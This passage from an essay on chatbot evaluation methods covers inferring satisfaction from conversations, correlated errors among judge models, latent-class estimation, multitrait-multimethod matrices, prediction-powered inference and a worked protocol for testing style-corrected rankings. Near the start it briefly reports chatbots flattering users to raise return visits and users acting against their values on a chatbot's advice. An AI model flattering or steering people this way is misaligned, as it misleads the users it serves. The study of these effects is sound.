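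Researchers can infer satisfaction from conversations without asking users to press a button. *Who's in Charge?* did this for regret, using language models to read 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It found signs that a user had acted against their own values on Claude's advice in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270. The paper considers this a minimum, because people who regret taking advice may never return to tell the chatbot, and because the analysis looked at each conversation separately.

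The main language model's ratings were within one level of a human's in more than 95% of test cases. This is a lenient standard because there are only four levels, from none to severe, so a classifier that always answered "mild" would fail only on the severe cases. A language model used to infer satisfaction may also have its own style bias, so researchers should check whether its verdicts change when they give it only the user's messages.

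Such studies depend on private conversations that outside researchers usually can't see. Ordinary Claude conversations are available even to the company only for a limited period, so the researchers had to use conversations with thumbs feedback to study changes over a year. A university group can recruit volunteers instead, but people who know that researchers are reading their conversations may not ask about their health or their marriage.

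Later judgments also take time to collect. Someone who asks for a recipe can judge it the same day, but someone who asks about a career change may need a year and will have had plenty of other advice by then.

Return visits are a quick, inexpensive proxy for satisfaction, but they can be misleading. A chatbot that settles a tax question in one visit gets fewer returns than one that takes three. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery made people more inclined to come back. Companies also profit from return visits, so they have a reason to prefer whichever correction ranks their most engaging models highest. A team that uses return visits should at least survey some people who didn't come back, to find out whether they were dissatisfied or had got what they needed.

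## What several imperfect criteria can show together

Expert graders may reward length, checkable tasks cover only some requests, task trials are noisy, and flattery can raise users' satisfaction. One remedy is to use several criteria and see whether they agree, but agreement is strong evidence only if the criteria tend to make different mistakes.

### Three criteria with the same bias

Suppose two models are equally likely to be the better one, and three criteria each have a 70% chance of identifying it. If their errors are independent and all three favor the same model, the chance that they are right is 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³), or 93%. If their errors always coincide, because all three reward length, the chance stays at 70%. Raw Arena votes, thumbs-up ratings and a judge model that favors long answers could easily share errors in this way.

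Two good criteria will often agree because both are often right, so the more important test is whether an error by one makes an error by the other more likely. A team can check this on a small set of answer pairs where it trusts the correct verdict. If each criterion is wrong on 20% of pairs and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 4%. If both are wrong on 12%, their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

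A standard formula converts *n* criteria into an equivalent number of independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, three criteria are worth 1.5.

Judge models share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their labels with the majority view of 100 people. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a few of these errors may be reasonable readings that most people didn't share.

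Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same problem when judges compared chatbot answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Using different companies' models therefore doesn't guarantee independence. The judges' accuracy also matters. Adding weaker models raised the effective number of independent judges to 3.8, but the larger panel was slightly less accurate than the majority vote of the three strong judges (91.5% against 93.3%).

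### Latent-class estimation

*Latent-class* methods estimate how accurate several tests are when nobody knows the truth. They treat the truth as a hidden category and find the error rates that best explain how often the tests agree. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows that two tests are enough if researchers apply both to two populations with different rates of disease.

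Two tests can give four combinations of results. The proportions add up to 100%, so each population provides three independent numbers, and two populations provide six. There are also six unknowns: the false positive and false negative rates of each test, and the rate of disease in each population. The calculation works only if the tests' errors are independent given whether the person has the disease, and each test's error rates are the same in both populations.

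Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data on 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a study at a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases, close to the 3.0% and 3.3% found in an earlier study of 362 patients with confirmed tuberculosis. The method worked well here, but they had justified assuming independence by describing tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test, and two skin tests are a less convincing example.

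For chatbots, the hidden truth could be which of two answers is more correct, and the tests could be voters, a judge model and experts. Suppose each is right about 80% of pairs, and the better answer is equally likely to be on the left or the right. If the errors are independent, any two criteria agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of pairs. With three criteria, an evaluator can work backward from the agreement rates *A* to the accuracy *p* of each:

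(2p₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

Setting all three agreement rates to 68% gives the right answer, 80%.

Now suppose the voters and the judge model share a length bias, so they are both wrong on 12% of pairs instead of 4%. Each is still right 80% of the time, but they now agree on 84% of pairs. Their agreement with the experts stays at 68%, and the formula gives:

| Criterion | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when voters and judge share errors |
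|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 80% | 80% | 91% |
| Judge model | 80% | 80% | 91% |
| Experts | 80% | 80% | 72% |

The method counts the extra agreement as accuracy, so it overrates the two criteria that share a length bias and underrates the experts, who don't have it. An evaluator who trusted these estimates might drop the experts.

Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found a similar effect in simulations with four related blood tests and one independent test. When the four tended to miss the same infections, a model that assumed independence underestimated how often the fifth test correctly gave healthy people a negative result. The model's 95% intervals contained the true value in only 8% of simulations. This is probably because the model counted infections that all four missed as healthy cases,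 so the fifth test seemed wrong when it detected them. Assuming that one imperfect test was perfect produced even worse estimates.

Shared errors can make a test look better or worse than it is. In *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test*, Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012) studied direct comparisons between a test and an imperfect reference. When the two moderately shared errors, the test's ability to detect disease looked too low where the disease was rare and too high where it was common. Torrance‐Rynard and Walter (1997) found that assuming independent errors often causes little bias, but can cause more when a disease is rare and the tests give many false positives.

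Statisticians can allow for shared errors if they know which tests share them. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that separates quality from other influences on judge models, such as a bias toward long answers. It reduced errors by up to 26.8% across 12 benchmarks. By default, though, it assumes that the strongest influence the judges share is quality, so if that influence were style, the method would label style as quality. The researchers suggest using a small set of human ratings as a safeguard, but those ratings would have to be free of the same bias.

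Established methods of combining votes, including a latent-class one, also did little to improve Kohli's panel, closing at most 11% of the gap between its accuracy and that of independent judges. Latent-class estimates are therefore most useful when the criteria rely on unrelated methods, such as a program that runs code and a reader who checks the explanation. Even then, error rates may differ between, say, coding and medical questions, which would violate the assumption that they are the same in both groups.

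### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check whether a measure reflects the trait it is named after or the method used to obtain it. Their *multitrait-multimethod matrix* is a table of correlations between at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which uses the matrix to assess ergonomic tests, lists the criteria for reading it. The most important is that measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method.

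Suppose voters and specialists each rate 30 models twice, once for substance and once for style. These correlations are invented, and the numbers in parentheses show how well each rating agrees with itself when repeated:

| | Substance, voters | Style, voters | Substance, specialists | Style, specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substance, voters | (0.90) | | | |
| Style, voters | 0.75 | (0.90) | | |
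| Substance, specialists | 0.55 | 0.30 | (0.85) | |
| Style, specialists | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.30 | (0.85) |

Voters' and specialists' ratings of substance correlate moderately, at 0.55. That is higher than the correlations between one group's ratings of substance and the other group's ratings of style, which are 0.30 and 0.35. But voters' ratings of substance correlate at 0.75 with their own ratings of style, a problem the 0.55 alone would not show. When voters say an answer is more correct, they seem to be largely reporting how much they like its presentation.

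To test a correction, the team could replace the voters' substance ratings first with the raw score and then with the corrected one. A fall in the correlation with style wouldn't prove much, because the correction subtracts style by design. The correlation with the specialists' substance ratings should also rise. The correlation with style shouldn't need to reach zero, because better models may really present their answers better.

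The first requirement, that two measures of the same trait correlate at all, is easy to meet. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the criteria to personality traits in simulated users. The two measures of a trait were significantly correlated in 99% of 360 tests, but only 68% of the tests also distinguished that trait from the others.

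The matrix assumes that the methods are really different. If the specialists also reward length when they grade substance, the correlation of 0.55 partly reflects that shared bias. The matrix also needs many models. With 30, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from 0.24 to 0.76, so the comparison with 0.75 is uncertain. Rating several thousand individual answers would give much more precise correlations.

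### Correcting cheap labels with expert ones

*Prediction-powered inference* avoids the need for independent errors by measuring the cheap criterion's errors directly. It uses a small sample of expert verdicts to correct a large number of verdicts from, for example, a judge model. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimator:

estimate = p̂ − (1/m) Σ (Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ)

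Here p̂ is the judge model's average verdict on the large set. For each of the *m* pairs in the small set, Ŷⱼ is the judge's verdict and Yⱼ is the expert's. The sum divided by *m* is the judge's average error, which the estimator subtracts.

Suppose a judge model compares 10,000 pairs of answers from models that the raw and corrected rankings put in opposite orders. In 56% of the pairs, it picks the answer from the model placed higher by the corrected ranking as the more correct one. Experts and the judge then both grade another 500 pairs chosen at random. On 50 of these, only the judge picks that model's answer, and on 25, only the experts do. The judge's average error is therefore (50 − 25)/500, or 5 percentage points, and subtracting it from 56% gives an estimate of 51%.

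Combining the 500 expert grades with the judge's verdicts gives a 95% interval of about 47.5% to 54.5%, which is as precise as about 780 expert grades alone. The judge's verdicts alone would have given 55% to 57%, which is precise but wrongly supports the correction. The 500 expert grades alone would have been unbiased but less precise.

The gain depends on how often the judge agrees with the experts. In this example they disagree on 15% of pairs. If they disagreed on 25%, the estimate would be slightly less precise than one based on the experts alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the judge's verdicts by a weight λ, which can be small when the judge is poor. A well-chosen λ prevents the loss of precision, but a weak judge still adds little. If a judge agreed with experts on 65.7% of pairs, about as often as GDPval's automated grader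 did, combining its verdicts with 500 expert grades would give only about the precision of 550 expert grades alone. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) likewise found only a marginal gain from the weighted version when a language model's preferences correlated weakly with people's.

The experts have to grade a random sample of the same kind of pairs, because a judge's average error on short factual questions may not apply to long explanations. Arena complicates this by choosing which models to compare partly based on earlier votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings built from votes collected this way.

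The estimate also depends on the accuracy of the experts' verdicts. If the experts grade answers higher for being padded, the method will reproduce that bias, and the narrow interval will make the estimate look more reliable than it is.

### How much of the style coefficient is bias?

A team can also ask how much the answer matters before it pays for any new data. The raw score treats none of the style coefficient as bias, and the corrected score treats all of it as bias. A *sensitivity analysis* tries the values in between. The team multiplies the fitted style coefficient by a share from 0 to 1, holds it there and estimates the models' strengths again:

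P(A beats B) = logistic(X·β + share × γ̂·Z)

Here γ̂ is the coefficient from the full correction. A share of 0 gives the raw ranking and a share of 1 gives the corrected one. Ratings in between lie close to a straight line, so a spreadsheet is enough for a first look. These six models are invented:

| Model | Raw rating | Corrected rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,260 | 1,225 |
| B | 1,250 | 1,245 |
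| C | 1,220 | 1,180 |
| D | 1,195 | 1,190 |
| E | 1,160 | 1,130 |
| F | 1,142 | 1,148 |

Twelve of the 15 pairs keep the same order whatever share of the coefficient is bias, so a buyer choosing between B and C, which are one of those pairs, doesn't need to know the share. In the other three pairs, B passes A at a share of 0.33, F passes E at 0.50 and D passes C at 0.71.

A randomized trial of formatting could narrow the range. In the earlier example, formatting raised an answer's log-odds of winning by 0.10, while the regression subtracted 0.24. If all of the 0.10 were bias, the share would be 0.10/0.24, or about 0.42. B would then rank above A, but C and E would stay above D and F.

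The range from 0 to 1 isn't always wide enough. In the earlier example of models that ramble when they are unsure, the right share would be above 1. The analysis also assumes that the share is the same for every model and style feature. It doesn't account for random error in the ratings either, so if a pair keeps its order by two or three points, the difference may still be due to chance.

### Publishing both rankings

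Zilinskas and colleagues advise arenas to publish the raw and corrected rankings side by side. Publishing only one would conceal a judgment that the votes can't settle. The researchers caution that "movement is not validation", because a correction can change the rankings without being right. They also want arenas to say what a correction removes and to present removing it as a choice.

I​t is good advice for an arena, which serves people with different needs. But a company buying a chatbot has to pick one, and a developer has to decide which version to release. If the two rankings disagree, publishing both doesn't tell them what to do, and a developer can advertise whichever is more flattering. Often, though, the purpose settles the matter:

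| Purpose | What to use |
|---|---|
| Predict which answers similar users will choose as written | Raw ranking |
| Choose a model for an app that fixes length and removes formatting | Corrected ranking |
| Check whether further training improved more than presentation | Corrected ranking, with checkable tasks |
| Choose a model for medical or tax questions | Correctness grades or task success |

The raw ranking suits the first purpose even if voters are biased, because the new users will probably have the same bias. The corrected ranking suits the app because its users will never see the long, formatted answers that won votes. But the corrected ranking is only a prediction of how models will do in the app. A model that writes well at length may do badly under a word limit, so a small test inside the app would be better evidence.

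### A worked protocol

When the purpose doesn't determine the choice, a team has to test the correction. The following plan uses the six invented models above, with invented results.

1. **State the claim.** When the two rankings disagree about which of two models is better at factual questions, the corrected ranking's favorite gives more correct answers and helps more people find the right one.
2. **Fix the correction.** The team publishes the style features, the formula and the closing date for votes before anyone grades an answer.
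3. **List the discordant pairs.** The corrected ranking prefers B to A, D to C and F to E.
4. **Choose two criteria with different likely errors.** Specialists grade 1,880 decisive pairs of answers for correctness, and 3,102 people try to answer factual questions with one randomly assigned model each.
5. **Set the decision rule.** The team adopts the correction for factual questions if the 95% interval for the specialists' grades is entirely above 50% and the average difference in people's success is above zero. It rejects the correction if either interval lies entirely on the raw ranking's side. Any other result leaves the question open, and the team publishes both rankings.

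The specialists may reward longer answers, which would favor A, C and E, the models the correction moved down. Participants are more likely to overlook something in a long answer, which would favor B, D and F. So if both criteria favor the correction, a shared liking for length can't be the reason. If the correction made no difference and the errors were independent, the team would adopt it only about 1.3% of the time (2.5% × 50%).

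| Corrected ranking's favorite and rival | Favorite more correct, according to specialists | Success with favorite and with rival |
|---|---|---|
| B and A | 359 of 630 (57.0%) | 63.1% and 58.0% |
| D and C | 346 of 630 (54.9%) | 60.9% and 57.1% |
| F and E | 298 of 620 (48.1%) | 55.1% and 56.3% |
| All pairs | 1,003 of 1,880 (53.4%) | 59.7% and 57.1% |

The interval for the specialists' grades runs from 51.1% to 55.6%. People did 2.6 percentage points better with the chatbots that the corrected ranking places higher (interval −0.9 to 6.0). Under the rule, the team adopts the correction.

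It should also report that neither criterion supports putting F above E. In the sensitivity analysis, if the share of the style coefficient treated as bias is large enough to put D above C, it also puts F above E, so no single share fits all three results. The gap between 57.0% and 48.1% is hard to attribute to chance, so the share that is bias probably differs between these models. The result applies only to these six models. With three pairs, chance alone would favor the corrected ranking in all of them one time in eight.

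If the specialists had preferred the corrected ranking's favorites in only 47% of pairs, the interval would have run from 44.7% to 49.3%, and the team would have rejected the correction. To interpret such a result, the team should also have the specialists grade the padded copies suggested earlier. If the padded copies got better grades than the originals, the rejection could be a mistake caused by the specialists' tendency to favor padding. That bias would also make a result in favor of the correction more convincing, because the correction would have passed despite it.

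Grading the 1,880 decisive pairs costs about $22,000 at the earlier 15-minute price, or about $37,000 if 40% of all pairs are ties. Paying the participants £2.25 each adds about £7,000. Recruitment and task writing cost extra.

If a correction fails and the team revises it, for example by adding a style feature, the team needs newly graded answers to test the new version. Reusing the same grades would tune the correction to the criterion meant to test it.
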